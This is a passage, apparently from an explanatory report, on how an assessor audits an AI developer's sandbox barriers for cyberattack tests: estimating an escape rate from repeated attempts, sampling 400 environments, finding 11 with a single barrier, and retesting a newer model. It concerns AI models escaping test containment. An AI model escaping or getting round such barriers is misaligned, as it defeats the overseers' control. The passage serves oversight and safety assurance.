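The result is therefore good evidence that the escape rate is below about 1 percent. That would not be enough by itself. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in 2026, and a 1 percent rate across that many runs would mean more than 1,400 escapes. The second barrier should stop most of them, but only if the same fault can't disable both barriers, so the assessor also has to inspect the design.

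A year later, the developer has 400 test environments. The assessor checks 20 at random and finds one with only a single barrier. A new team had built that environment from an old template. With one failure in a sample of 20, the total among the 400 could plausibly be anywhere from one to nearly 100, so the assessor asks for an automated scan of all of them, which finds 11 with a single barrier.

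The board reopens the recommendation. The developer repairs the 11 environments and changes its software so that no cyberattack test can start without both barriers. New teams then no longer have to know the rule. Before the board closes the entry again, the assessor repeats the 300 attempts with the developer's newest model, because barriers that held in 2027 may not hold against a more capable one.
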